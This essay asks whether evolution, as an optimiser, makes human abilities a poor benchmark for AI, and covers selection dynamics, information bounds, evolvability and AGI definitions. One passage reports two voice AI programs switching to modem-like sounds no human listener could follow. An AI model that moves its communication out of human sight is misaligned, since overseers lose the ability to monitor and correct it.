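# Evolution as an optimiser, and whether human abilities are the right benchmark for artificial minds

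## The argument and the terms it uses

Researchers usually describe progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the stated goal of several AI companies, commonly means a system about as capable as a person across most mental tasks, and superintelligence means one that is far more capable. An argument from evolutionary biology casts doubt on this comparison. Human minds are a product of natural selection, the process by which heritable traits that lead to more offspring become more common over generations. Natural selection acted on ability at mathematics or formal logic only where that ability affected the number of offspring. So there is little reason to expect that people are as good at these things as a mind could be, or that every capable mind would share the human mix of strengths and weaknesses.

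In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Human minds came out of a search for reproductive success.
2. That search did not aim at abstract reasoning.
3. Human abilities therefore mark neither the limit of intelligence nor its natural shape.

In addition to the first two steps, the third relies on two assumptions. The first is that people are unlikely to be near the limit of reasoning by luck, which is possible because a search can find something excellent on a measure it never tracked. The second is that AI systems come from a different kind of search. The AI researcher Karpathy makes the second assumption explicit in *The space of minds*. He treats animal intelligence as a single point, or a small cloud, in a large space of possible minds, and he explains its position by the pressures on animals to survive in a dangerous physical world, reproduce, and deal with allies and rivals. Large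 language models, the systems behind chatbots, are instead shaped by pressures to imitate human text, solve set problems, and win users' approval.

Karpathy also makes a point that complicates step 2. Animals face many different tasks, and failure at any of them can mean death, so he thinks evolution presses harder towards general ability than present AI training does. Selection may have favoured flexible problem solving, in other words, without favouring abstract reasoning as such. (How general human minds really are is itself in dispute.)

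### Selection and training as searches

An *optimiser* is a process that searches among possible designs and tends to keep those that score higher on some measure. It need not come near the best design. Natural selection fits this definition. *Understanding Natural Selection* (2009), a review for teachers and students of biology, describes its two stages. First, mutation and the reshuffling of existing genes produce new variants, regardless of whether they will help. Then the variants whose bearers reproduce more become more common in the next generation.

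The measure here is *fitness*, meaning expected reproductive success. Biologists say "expected" because chance also affects how many offspring an animal has. If lightning kills one of two genetically identical animals before it breeds, they end up with different numbers of offspring, though neither had fitter traits. Health, strength and long life add to fitness only so far as they add descendants. The online essay *Thou Art Godshatter* gives the example of an organism with steel skin, which has no evolutionary advantage if its reproductive capacity falls by 1%. A talent for proof also adds to fitness only so far as it adds descendants, and this is all that step 2 strictly requires.

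An *adaptation* is a trait that spread because it raised fitness. A *by-product* is a trait that exists only because of other traits that selection favoured. PBS's *biggest evolution misconceptions part 2* counts the belief that every trait is an adaptation among the main popular errors about evolution. Even the large human brain may be partly a by-product. *Selection shapes diverse animal minds* (Leadbeater and Thornton, 2025) describes a model by González-Forero and Gómez-Robles of how bodies divide energy among brain, reproductive and other tissue. Applied to six lines of hominins (humans and their extinct relatives), the model reproduces many of the main patterns of brain growth. In the model, selection acts on fertility, and brains grow because development ties their size to fertility. This is only a suggestion from a simulation, because the modellers cannot yet explain why the tie is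 so tight.

Selection has no foresight. Phrases such as "evolution wanted people to like fatty food" are shorthand for a process that involves no wanting. According to the essay *An Alien God*, calories were reliably scarce for human ancestors, so genes whose carriers loved calories became more frequent. An engineer who planned ahead might have built a sense of taste that tracked what the body lacked, so that lettuce tasted delicious to someone short of vitamins. Selection sorts variants by how their bearers fare in current conditions, so adaptations always fit the conditions of past generations, and selection could not prepare for a world of cheap cheeseburgers. Even "selected for" and "favoured", which biologists use constantly, are shorthand. *Understanding Natural Selection* quotes Darwin's 1868 complaint that his own term, "natural selection", seemed "to imply conscious choice".

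In AI, the counterpart of fitness is the *training objective*, the measure that training raises or lowers, such as accuracy in predicting text or reward for a correct answer. Training resembles selection in that each adjustment depends on the current score. But engineers choose the objective, and they can plan ahead and replace it when they dislike the results, whereas nobody guided the evolution of human ancestors in this way.

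### Three claims in one conclusion

Step 3 contains three separate claims, and they need separate evidence.

The *ceiling claim* is that the best human performance is not the best possible performance. The claim holds for chess. Many people regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest human player ever, yet *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) points out that writing a program that plays much better than he does is no longer particularly difficult. The claim does not hold for every task, since a careful adult already plays noughts and crosses perfectly.

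The *difficulty claim* is that how hard a task is for people does not predict how hard it will be for machines. Its best-known support is Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess was easier for computers to master than walking.

The *testing claim* is that tests designed around human abilities can mislead evaluators when used on machines. For example, language models can score above the human average on IQ tests. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny that this establishes human-level general intelligence. They argue that success at such puzzles at best correlates with some wider capacity in humans, and that nothing guarantees the same correlation in machines.

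A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. A mind exactly like a human one, only much faster, would beat the best human performance on anything with a time limit, which fits the ceiling claim. But it would struggle with the same problems as people do, contrary to the difficulty claim. A pocket calculator fits the difficulty claim but not the testing claim. Long multiplication is hard for people and trivial for the calculator, but a sheet of multiplication problems is still a good test of whether the calculator multiplies correctly. The ceiling claim is also separate from the testing claim, and some prominent researchers accept the evidence for the first while basing their whole method on human tests.

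### People as a baseline and people as a template

Those researchers use people differently from the more modest *human baseline*, which is the measured score of a stated group of people on a task, used for comparison. *A2RBench* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) for abstract reasoning, gives an example. Five doctoral participants in computer science, five undergraduates in the same subject, and five undergraduates from other fields attempted 108 tasks with no time limit. Together they got 68.5% right, against 39.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model that newer ones have since overtaken. *A2RBench* presents its human score as a description of these groups, not as a single universal human level.

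Most tests lack human baselines of this quality. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests of image understanding and found that 49 gave a human baseline. Only one of those 49 stated a time limit for the people involved. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found a comparison with human performance in 146 cases and none in 305. For chemical and biological risk tests, the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them and under what conditions they worked. Without such details, readers can't tell whether "better than humans" means better than specialists with ample time or better than tired volunteers.

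The second use goes further. Every mind has a *cognitive profile*, a pattern of strengths and weaknesses across many kinds of task. The *human template* is the assumption that a capable mind should have the same abilities as humans, in roughly the same proportions. Someone who adopts it uses the human profile to decide which abilities to test and how much each should count, before comparing any scores.

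*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on test scores. The list has ten broad abilities, including mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed, each worth 10% of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 earned the full ten points for mathematics and none for the long-term storage of new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile "jagged", meaning uneven compared with the human one.

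Because the scoring rule caps each ability at ten points, a system that proved theorems beyond the reach of any mathematician would earn no more for mathematics than GPT-5 did. A system with no long-term memory storage could never score above 90%, however well it managed by other means. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are "far smarter on some specific tasks", but they keep the human template because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. This is a serious reason, since a definition needs some list of abilities and the human list at least has a long record of testing behind it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, rates this approach highly for naming its reference group precisely, but it also classes the weights and the adaptation of the tests to machines as discretionary choices that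 require disclosure.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to using human abilities as the template. They ask why apes are not the standard, since apes presumably have general intelligence too. Humans learn language easily and reason badly about abstract propositions, so a standard copied from people will give weight to what humans happen to do well. They don't expect a neutral list of tasks to replace it, because for any weighting of the tasks there will be another that is about as plausible and yields a very different total.

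The evolutionary argument applies to the template, because using it means treating the outcome of one species' history as the form that intelligence ought to take. The argument does not apply to baselines. A baseline records that certain people scored, say, 68.5% on certain tasks, which may be useful to anyone deciding whether a machine can take over those tasks. In practice, templates and baselines are often used together. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose to divide general intelligence into ten faculties, drawing on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, and to test AI systems on each. They would then give the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of adults and place each system within the spread of human scores. The ten faculties are the template and the adults' scores are the baseline, and a reader could reasonably trust the baseline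 while doubting the template.

### The ladder from animals to machines

The template rests on an older picture, a single ladder with simple animals at the bottom and people near the top. Aristotle introduced the idea of this scale of nature to Western thought. Writers on AI have added rungs, so that machines climb from narrow skill through human level to superintelligence. Modern biology rejects the ladder for species in general, because every living species stands at the end of its own line of descent, but the ladder has lasted longer in the study of minds. Leadbeater and Thornton note that Darwin described the mental difference between humans and the higher animals as one of degree, not kind. According to Barton and Barrett's *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025), the dominant approach in comparative psychology still treats intelligence as a general capacity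 that varies continuously across species. The review *In what sense are dogs special?* mentions a recent revival of attempts to rank species on one scale, but favours explaining each species' abilities by its way of life and ancestry.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) brought the objection to the ladder into the debate on AI in *The AI Cargo Cult*. He argues that intelligence is many kinds of thinking that vary separately. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do, but it is poor at much else. Nobody has managed to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla correctly by intelligence. Kelly describes the human mind as a very specific type, in a corner of the space of possible minds, that evolved to keep one species alive. He concludes that the phrase "smarter than humans" has no meaning.

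The last conclusion is too strong. Without a single scale, we can't rank many pairs of minds, including the squirrel and the person. But a machine that outscored people on every ability would rank higher under any weighting of those abilities, and calling it smarter would then be clear enough. To exclude such a machine, Kelly needs a further premise, which he takes from engineering. He says no design can be best in every dimension, because improving one makes another worse. He also asks what evidence there is that the limit of intelligence lies beyond us. Since he grants that calculators already surpass people at arithmetic, he must be asking about ability as a whole rather than single tasks. Kelly therefore criticises the human template but is unpersuaded by the broadest form of the ceiling claim.

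*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), found his case against superhuman AI unconvincing. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues more specifically that the trade-offs constraining human cognition do not limit artificial minds in the same way. He and his critics can agree that trade-offs exist, but they differ over how many of the limits on human thinking would apply to any mind and how many are specific to brains built by natural selection.

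## How natural selection searches and how fast it can go

Whether human minds are anywhere near the limit of intelligence depends partly on how well natural selection searched, which biologists can quantify. A new mutation, even a helpful one, usually disappears, and one that survives takes hundreds of generations to spread. But selection can also act on thousands of small genetic differences at once, which makes it much faster than the spread of a single mutation suggests.

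### One cycle of selection

Suppose 10% of a population carries a gene variant that arose from an earlier mutation. Carriers have, on average, 1.03 times as many offspring as the rest, and offspring inherit their parents' variants. In the next generation, carriers make up about 10.27% of the population, and this change in frequency is the only record of what worked. The cycle then repeats from the new frequency.

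The replicator equation describes this process. A variant's frequency p changes at the rate p × (f − F), where f is the variant's fitness and F is the population's average fitness. Under this equation, average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness, a result known as Fisher's theorem. If all individuals are equally fit, selection does not change the variants' frequencies.

Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, explain that the replicator equation moves a population along the "natural gradient" of average fitness. A gradient is the direction of steepest ascent, which depends on how one measures distance. In percentage points, a variant's rise from 1% to 2% of the population is as large as a rise from 50% to 51%. The natural gradient instead uses a distance based on how easily an observer could tell two populations apart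 by sampling them, which makes the rise from 1% to 2% about four times as large as the other. This distance is based on Fisher information, which Frank (2009), in *Natural Selection Maximizes Fisher Information*, argues is the intrinsic measure for natural selection.

For a trait such as body size, the population average changes at a rate equal to how steeply fitness changes with the trait, multiplied by the existing variation in that trait. A trait that doesn't vary can't respond to selection, however useful a change would be. Selection also uses up variation, so mutation and recombination (the reshuffling of parents' genes) have to supply more.

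The result holds for an infinite population with fixed fitness values, no mutation and no chance events. Even then, a gradient points uphill only from where the population stands, and carries no information about a higher peak elsewhere. (Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, is local in the same way.)

### How a new variant spreads

A new variant in a finite population starts as a single copy, so whether it spreads depends heavily on chance. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives two standard formulas in an online essay, *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007). If carriers have 1 + s times as many offspring as others, a new variant has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population (fixation). If it spreads, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size.

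| Advantage (s) | Population (N) | Chance of fixation | Generations needed | Years, at 25 per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100,000 | 6% | 768 | 19,000 |
| 3% | 500,000 | 6% | 875 | 22,000 |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 2% | 2,763 | 69,000 |

The chance of fixation is low because one unlucky death can wipe out a variant with a single carrier. Suppose the number of copies each copy leaves follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events) with mean 1 + s. If π is the chance that a line of copies survives indefinitely, then 1 − π = e^(−(1+s)π), and π is close to 2s for small s. A surviving variant that grows by a fraction s per generation needs about ln(N)/s generations to go from one copy to a large share of the population, and about as long again to displace the last of its rivals.

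A useful variant that dies out can arise again, but the wait is long. With a copying error rate of one in 100 million per DNA base, a particular mutation appears about once every hundred generations in a population of a million. If each new copy has a 6% chance of spreading, the average wait for one that does is around 1,700 generations, longer than the variant then takes to spread.

These formulas are approximations that fail in several situations. For large advantages, 2s is too high: at s = 0.5 it gives 100%, whereas the equation for π gives 58%. For very small advantages, 2s is too low, because even a variant with no effect has a 1/N chance of taking over by luck. When s is well below 1/N (0.01% in a population of 10,000), selection hardly affects the outcome. The factor of 2 also depends on how much family sizes vary. In the Moran model, which Otwinowski and LaMont cite, one individual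 reproduces and one dies at each step, and a variant with a 1% advantage dies out 99% of the time, not 98%. Both formulas also assume that s stays constant and that no other variant under selection interferes.

Traits that need several parts evolve even more slowly. In Yudkowsky's example, gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to individuals who also have gene A. While 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, and its chance of fixation is 0.1%. B is therefore unlikely to spread until A is common, and a third gene that depends on B is unlikely to spread until B is common. Each stage takes perhaps a thousand generations. A programmer can write a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, because they can write one part in anticipation of another. This comparison is fair for long chains of dependent changes, but less fair for traits such as height, which depend on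 many genes with small effects, because selection can shift all of those genes in the same generation.

### How much information selection can accumulate

Selection can be measured in bits of information, each of which halves the number of possibilities. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky reasoned that if two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed, selection picks one in eight, which is three bits. Drawing on work by R. P. Worden, he put the rate for mammals at about one bit per generation for the entire gene pool. He also argued that removing a harmful mutation takes, on average, one death or one failure to breed. From this and the rate of DNA copying errors in mammals, he calculated that selection could maintain at most 100 million meaningful DNA bases, or 25 megabytes.

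Yudkowsky's own simulation failed to confirm the calculation, and he added a warning to the post. His later account, *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, explains the error. Removing a mutation may require a death, but one death can remove many mutations, because the individuals who die tend to carry more of them than average. If individuals carry M harmful mutations on average and mate at random, the better and worse halves of the population differ by about √M mutations. Removing the worse half therefore lowers the average by about √M, not by one. Under these conditions, the information that selection can maintain is proportional to the inverse square of the error rate, so halving the error rate quadruples the information.

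The physicist David MacKay had found a similar effect for the gain of new information. In his model, a population without recombination gains at most about one bit per generation, while one with recombination can gain on the order of √G bits, where G is the size of the genome. For a genome of 100 million sites, that is around 10,000 bits. But MacKay assumed that each gene adds its own fixed amount to fitness. Where genes are useful only in combination, recombination breaks up combinations that worked, so its benefit may be much smaller.

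Hledík, Barton and Tkačik proved a more general bound in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022). They measure, in bits, how much selection changes the range of outcomes that evolution would produce. If selection determines the letter at n positions in the DNA, that counts as 2n bits, since each position has four possible letters. The gain per generation is at most k × N × C bits, where N is again the population size and C measures how much fitness varies between individuals. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection acts on both parents.

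The older one-bit limits lacked the factor N because they described strong selection. If only the carriers of one variant can breed, that variant takes over in a single generation, but the population gains only one bit per unit of fitness variation. When selection on each site is weak, the population can gain up to N bits per unit. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 sites, each of which changed fitness by 1%. Selection stored only about 0.09 bits at each site, but 88 bits across all the sites.

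With a population of 10,000 and a modest C of 0.03, the bound allows 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains. So selection can in principle exceed one bit per generation, but the actual rate in human ancestors could have been far below 600 bits.

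A genome could also contain far more useful bits than selection has fixed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this point in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. He compared evolution to a program in which most code appears at random or follows mechanically from earlier code, and a programmer can fix only a limited number of bits. Yudkowsky agreed that this can happen in biology, for example when a gene is duplicated and the copy mutates to do a different job.

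### Selection as a restricted kind of learning

These bounds apply to the amount of information, regardless of what it encodes. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which mechanisms selection can find in a reasonable time. His paper *Evolvability* (2009) treats evolution as a form of learning with very limited feedback.

In Valiant's model, an organism faces n yes-or-no conditions, such as whether each of n proteins is present, and each combination of conditions has a best response. The organism responds according to a built-in rule, gaining a point when it gives the best response and losing a point otherwise, so its average score lies between −1 and 1. Each generation tests a limited number of mutated rules on a limited number of experiences. A mutated rule that scores clearly better replaces the current one. If no rule does clearly better, one that scores about the same may replace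 it. He calls a class of target rules *evolvable* if this process can get as close as desired to any target in the class, from any starting rule, without resources that grow exponentially with n.

Some rules evolve easily. Suppose the best policy is to respond only when conditions 1, 2 and 3 all hold, and that every combination of conditions is equally common. An organism that always responds is wrong seven times out of eight. A mutation that makes it respond only when an irrelevant condition 4 holds reduces this to half the time. Later mutations can add the right conditions and drop the wrong one. Valiant proved that all rules of this type, called monotone conjunctions, are evolvable when the combinations are equally common.

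Parity rules, by contrast, can be learned but can't evolve in Valiant's sense. Under a parity rule, the organism should respond when an odd number of conditions in some particular set hold. If it has the wrong set, its rule agrees with the correct one in exactly half of all cases and scores zero, whether the set is wrong by one condition or by twenty. Getting closer to the correct set therefore doesn't raise the score until the set is exactly right, and with 50 conditions there are about 10^15 possible sets. A learner that sees individual examples gets from each one an equation about which conditions belong to the set, and can solve the equations with ordinary algebra once it has slightly more than 50 of them.

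Vitaly Feldman later proved that a class is evolvable exactly when an algorithm can learn it from "correlational statistical queries", which return only an estimate of how well a proposed rule correlates with the target (Kanade, 2011, *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*). He also showed that even conjunctions are not evolvable if the process has to work for every possible distribution of conditions. Part of the difficulty comes from the feedback. With certain other scoring methods, which penalise large errors more than small ones, evolution can learn as much as an algorithm that uses a broader range of statistical queries, but it still cannot learn parity.

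*Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (Fidalgo and Ye, 2025) tested the model on problems with 5 to 50 conditions, with up to 500 generations per run. Parity evolved only at the smallest size. Monotone conjunctions succeeded in little more than one generation at every size, but this is weak evidence of an efficient search. A conjunction of ten conditions holds in about one case in a thousand, so a rule that almost never responds would already pass the test. The results on neutral mutations, which leave the score about the same, are more informative. For majority rules, which respond when at least half of the conditions hold, banning neutral mutations reduced the success rate to 60% with ten conditions and to zero with 20 or more. Random drift among rules with similar scores was evidently an important part of the search.

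Selection can be slow to extract information even where there is a fitness slope to follow. Miller-Dickson, Rose and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm*, used the Moran model with two genotypes, one twice as fit as the other, and measured how quickly the population "identified" the better one by shifting towards it. They compared this with a statistical learner that watched births and deaths and updated its probabilities. The learner could reach the answer several times faster, though its confidence swung more on the way. It could choose the mixture of genotypes at which the next birth or death would be most informative, whereas selection moves the population away from that mixture as the fitter type becomes common.

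Valiant's results limit the rules that selection can build directly into an organism, but not what the organism can learn during its life. For example, anyone who can count can tell whether an odd number of lamps are lit, although selection could not have installed an arbitrary parity rule for 50 lamps. Valiant suggests that evolution passed through many stages, each with a target that earlier stages and the environment had brought within reach. A brain that learns from individual examples may have been such a target, and once it existed, the limits on evolvable rules no longer applied to everything the organism could do.

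### What fits in a genome

The size of the genome gives another reason to think that selection worked mainly through learning. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. At two bits each, these can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and they probably hold far less because much of the sequence is to some degree random. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, allows eight bits for the strength of each synapse, or 100 terabytes in total. That is more than 130,000 times the genome's capacity, and the genome also has to specify the rest of the body.

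The genome's 3 billion base pairs take about 750 megabytes to store, almost twice the 400 megabytes or so that Erdil gives. He also writes that human genomes compress to 4 megabytes because people share most of their DNA. That is roughly the space needed to record how one person differs from a reference genome that is already available, not the amount of information needed to specify a human brain. The argument doesn't depend on either figure, since the mismatch is enormous even at 750 megabytes.

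Erdil concludes that the genome can specify only general features, such as the brain's architecture, its learning rules and some basic instincts, and that experience has to set most of the individual connections. On this view, evolution is more like designing a neural network and its training method than like training the network. This still leaves room for some inborn knowledge, because a few genes can lay down millions of similar connections, just as a short program can draw a huge, regular pattern. But the genome cannot contain an arbitrary list of connection strengths, so most of an adult's detailed knowledge, including any mathematics, must have come from learning.

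### What it would take to run evolution again

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated how much computation it would take to repeat the search that produced human intelligence. They counted only nervous systems, reasoning that engineers don't need to reinvent the chemistry of cells. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, they have 10^24 in total, which Shulman and Bostrom multiplied by ten to include all other animals. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a simulation would have to run these neurons a billion times faster than real time. Simulating one neuron in real time takes from about one operation per second for very coarse models to about 10^10 for the most detailed.

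The published estimate is 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS (floating-point operations per second), but its inputs multiply to about 10^34 at the low end. Either low-end figure is far more than existing hardware can provide. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10^16 FLOPS, and a million H100 chips, which are commonly used for AI, would provide around 10^21.

A direct rerun would be very wasteful, however, because evolution was an inefficient way to search for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom list several reasons:

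- Selection rewards intelligence only when its benefits exceed its costs, such as energy use and slower maturation.
- In very dangerous environments animals die before much learning can pay off.
- Populations get stuck on local peaks that an engineer would notice and avoid, for instance by setting a series of gradually harder tests.
- Much selection acts on unrelated traits, as in the endless contest between immune systems and parasites.
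- Mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring, and selection makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects.

They could not say how much less computation an engineer would need by avoiding these inefficiencies, and wrote that the reduction might be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Their estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, which real animals already had. These uncertainties make the estimate of little use for predicting when AI will reach a given level. The list of inefficiencies is more useful, because it gives specific reasons to doubt that natural selection came close to the best possible minds.

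### Why human existence is weak evidence

Human intelligence may be very hard to produce even though a blind process produced it, as Shulman and Bostrom point out. Anyone able to ask the question will find that evolution succeeded, however unlikely success was. If human-level intelligence evolved on only one life-bearing planet in 10^1000, the inhabitants of that planet would still look back on a history in which it evolved.

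How much this weakens the argument depends on an unresolved dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of some relevant kind. If that kind is "evolved intelligent beings", all of them see that intelligence evolved, so the observation doesn't favour easy evolution over hard. Under the *self-indication assumption*, one's existence is also evidence for theories on which there are more observers. Easy evolution produces vastly more observers, so this assumption favours it by a factor of up to 10^1000, enough to overwhelm almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people object to reaching so strong a conclusion almost without looking at the world. The same assumption also implies that anyone who starts by giving any chance to there being infinitely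 many observers like us should become certain of it.

People who reject the self-indication assumption can still learn how hard intelligence is to evolve from animals outside the human line, since observers were not bound to find that those animals had evolved it too. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a small wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use. Crows and elephants, whose lines split from the human one about 300 million and 100 million years ago, are also impressively intelligent. This suggests that evolving a clever animal from one with a simple nervous system is not extraordinarily hard. But all these animals inherited their nervous systems from the same ancestor, so nervous systems themselves may have been a lucky accident. Getting from a crow's abilities to a person's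 could also have required a very unlikely step.

### Whether "optimiser" is the right word

One might object to calling evolution an optimiser, because it is so wasteful and depends so much on luck. In general, natural selection does not maximise anything. Chance eliminates most beneficial mutations while they are rare, and in small populations it can spread slightly harmful ones to every member. Under Fisher's theorem, selection raises average fitness, but only when fitness values are constant, and in nature they often depend on what other organisms do. A tree that grows taller than its neighbours gets more light, so selection favours height until all the trees are tall. The forest then catches no more light than it did before, and every tree uses resources to grow and maintain a long trunk.

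Artem Kaznatcheev, who applies the theory of computation to biology, showed in 2019 that a population may be unable to reach even a local peak in any realistic time. On some fitness landscapes with only one peak and an uphill path from every point, a population that always moves to the fittest neighbouring variant needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of genes. So a species that has had plenty of time to evolve may still not have reached the best design, or even one that no single mutation could improve.

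These objections defeat the claims that evolution finds the best design or always raises average fitness. Evolution still meets the weaker definition of an optimiser, which requires only a tendency to keep higher-scoring designs. When heritable differences in fitness are large enough to outweigh chance, fitter variants tend to spread, even if a variant's fitness depends on its rivals and changes as they change. Valiant notes that without this tendency, evolution would be a random search and would have needed far too long to produce the complexity of living things.

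The ceiling claim requires selection to be an optimiser only in the weak sense, and every failure to maximise makes the claim more plausible. The opposite view, that human reasoning must be close to its limit because selection had so long to improve it, requires a strong optimiser. It assumes that selection was aimed at reasoning, could find the best design, and had enough time to reach it.

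## Why selection leaves human thinking below what is possible

Evolution favours better thinking only while it leads to more descendants, so even a search that always found the fittest design would have stopped short of the best possible thinker. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, use this point to test proposals for enhancing humans, such as a drug that improves memory. They ask why we have not already evolved the change if it would be an improvement. Someone who has no answer should suspect a hidden drawback. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, mention that mice engineered for better memory were also more sensitive to pain.

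There are three kinds of good explanation for why selection left human thinking below what is possible. Conditions may have changed, so that a trade-off that suited our ancestors no longer suits us. We may value something other than fitness. Or selection may have been unable to produce the better design.

By design, the test overrates evolution, treating it as a superb engineer. As Bostrom and colleagues point out, this makes the test too cautious, so a proposal that passes anyway is more credible. The ceiling claim gains credibility in the same way, because changed trade-offs and differing values would leave room for better minds even if selection searched perfectly.

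### What a better brain would have cost

The human brain makes up about 2% of body mass and uses about 20% of the body's energy. For someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day, that is about 400. In newborns the share is about 60%, so during pregnancy and nursing a growing brain uses energy the mother also needs. When food was often scarce, selection favoured extra brain tissue only if it helped its owners leave more descendants despite the energy it used. Bats that hunt in uncluttered surroundings, where food needs are high and mental demands low, have relatively small brains.

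Birth imposed another limit, because walking upright constrains the width of the birth canal and therefore the size of a newborn's head. Babies could have been born with smaller heads and grown more afterwards, but a longer childhood meant more years in which a child could die before reproducing.

For people with plenty of food, access to caesarean sections and safe childhoods, these drawbacks are now much smaller. A brain that used twice as much energy would need another 400 kilocalories a day, about as many as in a modest meal. Bostrom and Sandberg conclude that slightly longer brain growth, or more mental energy, might now be worth having even though it would have lowered fitness in the past.

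It is much less clear how much better such a brain would think. Bostrom and colleagues put the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability at about 0.4, so size statistically accounts for only about 16% of the variation in ability between people. The correlation also doesn't guarantee that adding tissue to a given brain would improve its thinking.

Brains also have to divide their capacity between tasks. Our ancestors needed to notice predators and enemies at the edge of their vision, but did not need to concentrate on abstract work for hours. More capacity for handling abstract symbols might have left less for smell, planning movements or finding the way home. An engineer can build a machine for abstract work without giving it a sense of smell. The machine can also use far more power than a hunter-gatherer's diet could supply. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single H100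 chip draws up to 700, and AI companies run many thousands of chips together. These companies still face trade-offs involving money, electricity and heat.

### Other values and unreachable designs

Some abilities matter more to people than they did to reproduction. Bostrom and colleagues list mathematical ability, long-term memory and concentration among the traits that may make a life go better. Selection may even have favoured traits that interfere with thinking. Anxiety, boredom and envy of other people's status may have helped our ancestors reproduce, but they also distract someone working on a proof.

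Selection could not produce designs that need materials no cell can make, such as a high-performance silicon chip. Bostrom and colleagues add that this limit explains a missing ability only if selection could not have achieved the same effect by other means. Signalling speed is a fair test of this condition. Vertebrates evolved an insulating sheath that speeds up nerve signals, so selection evidently favoured speed. Yet even the fastest fibres carry signals at only around 100 metres per second, more than a million times slower than wires and optical fibres, where signals travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.

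Selection can also fail to produce a useful change because every small step towards it is harmful. The standard example is the human appendix. Losing it might have raised fitness, but a smaller appendix becomes inflamed more easily, so selection could not remove it gradually. Selection may also have had too little time, because new variants spread slowly.

### Three limits that all human minds share

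*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces many features of human thought to three limits. A person has one lifetime in which to learn, one brain to compute with, and no way to copy its contents into another brain.

A lifetime offers less than a million hours of experience, and people must learn some things much sooner. Those who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived. Humans therefore learn quickly from little data. This requires strong *inductive biases*, meaning anything other than the data that influences a learner's conclusions. Griffiths suggests that evolution supplied many of these biases, in effect training each learner in advance. The limited human lifespan may also help explain childhood. Information gathered early remains useful for longer, so it makes sense to explore when young and rely on existing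 knowledge later.

People break problems into parts because a single brain has limited capacity. Any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but finding these solutions takes a great deal of computation, and they follow no pattern that a person could easily learn. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using methods that can be explained in a short booklet. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred standard sequences and work through intermediate goals, such as completing one side.

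People can't copy what they know into one another, so they need language, teaching and institutions that preserve knowledge after its discoverers die, and even then communication is slow. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice programs, after establishing that both were AI, switched from English to modem-like sounds that no human listener could follow.

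Two of these limits mostly don't apply to machines. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a person could speak in 5,000 years of nonstop talking. According to Xie and Alanwar, a person takes in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20. Engineers can also copy a trained system exactly, so what it has learned can survive the loss of any one machine.

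Machines have more computation than humans, but still not enough for many problems. Griffiths argues that a system with enough computation needs no intermediate goals and can plan all the way to the end. But chess has far more possible games than any computer could examine, so chess programs, like human players, stop searching early and estimate who is ahead. Language models also often solve hard problems in written steps. Some human habits may therefore reappear in any mind that faces problems too big for it, while others, such as learning from a few examples, may depend on how little data humans get.

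### The estimate of ten bits per second

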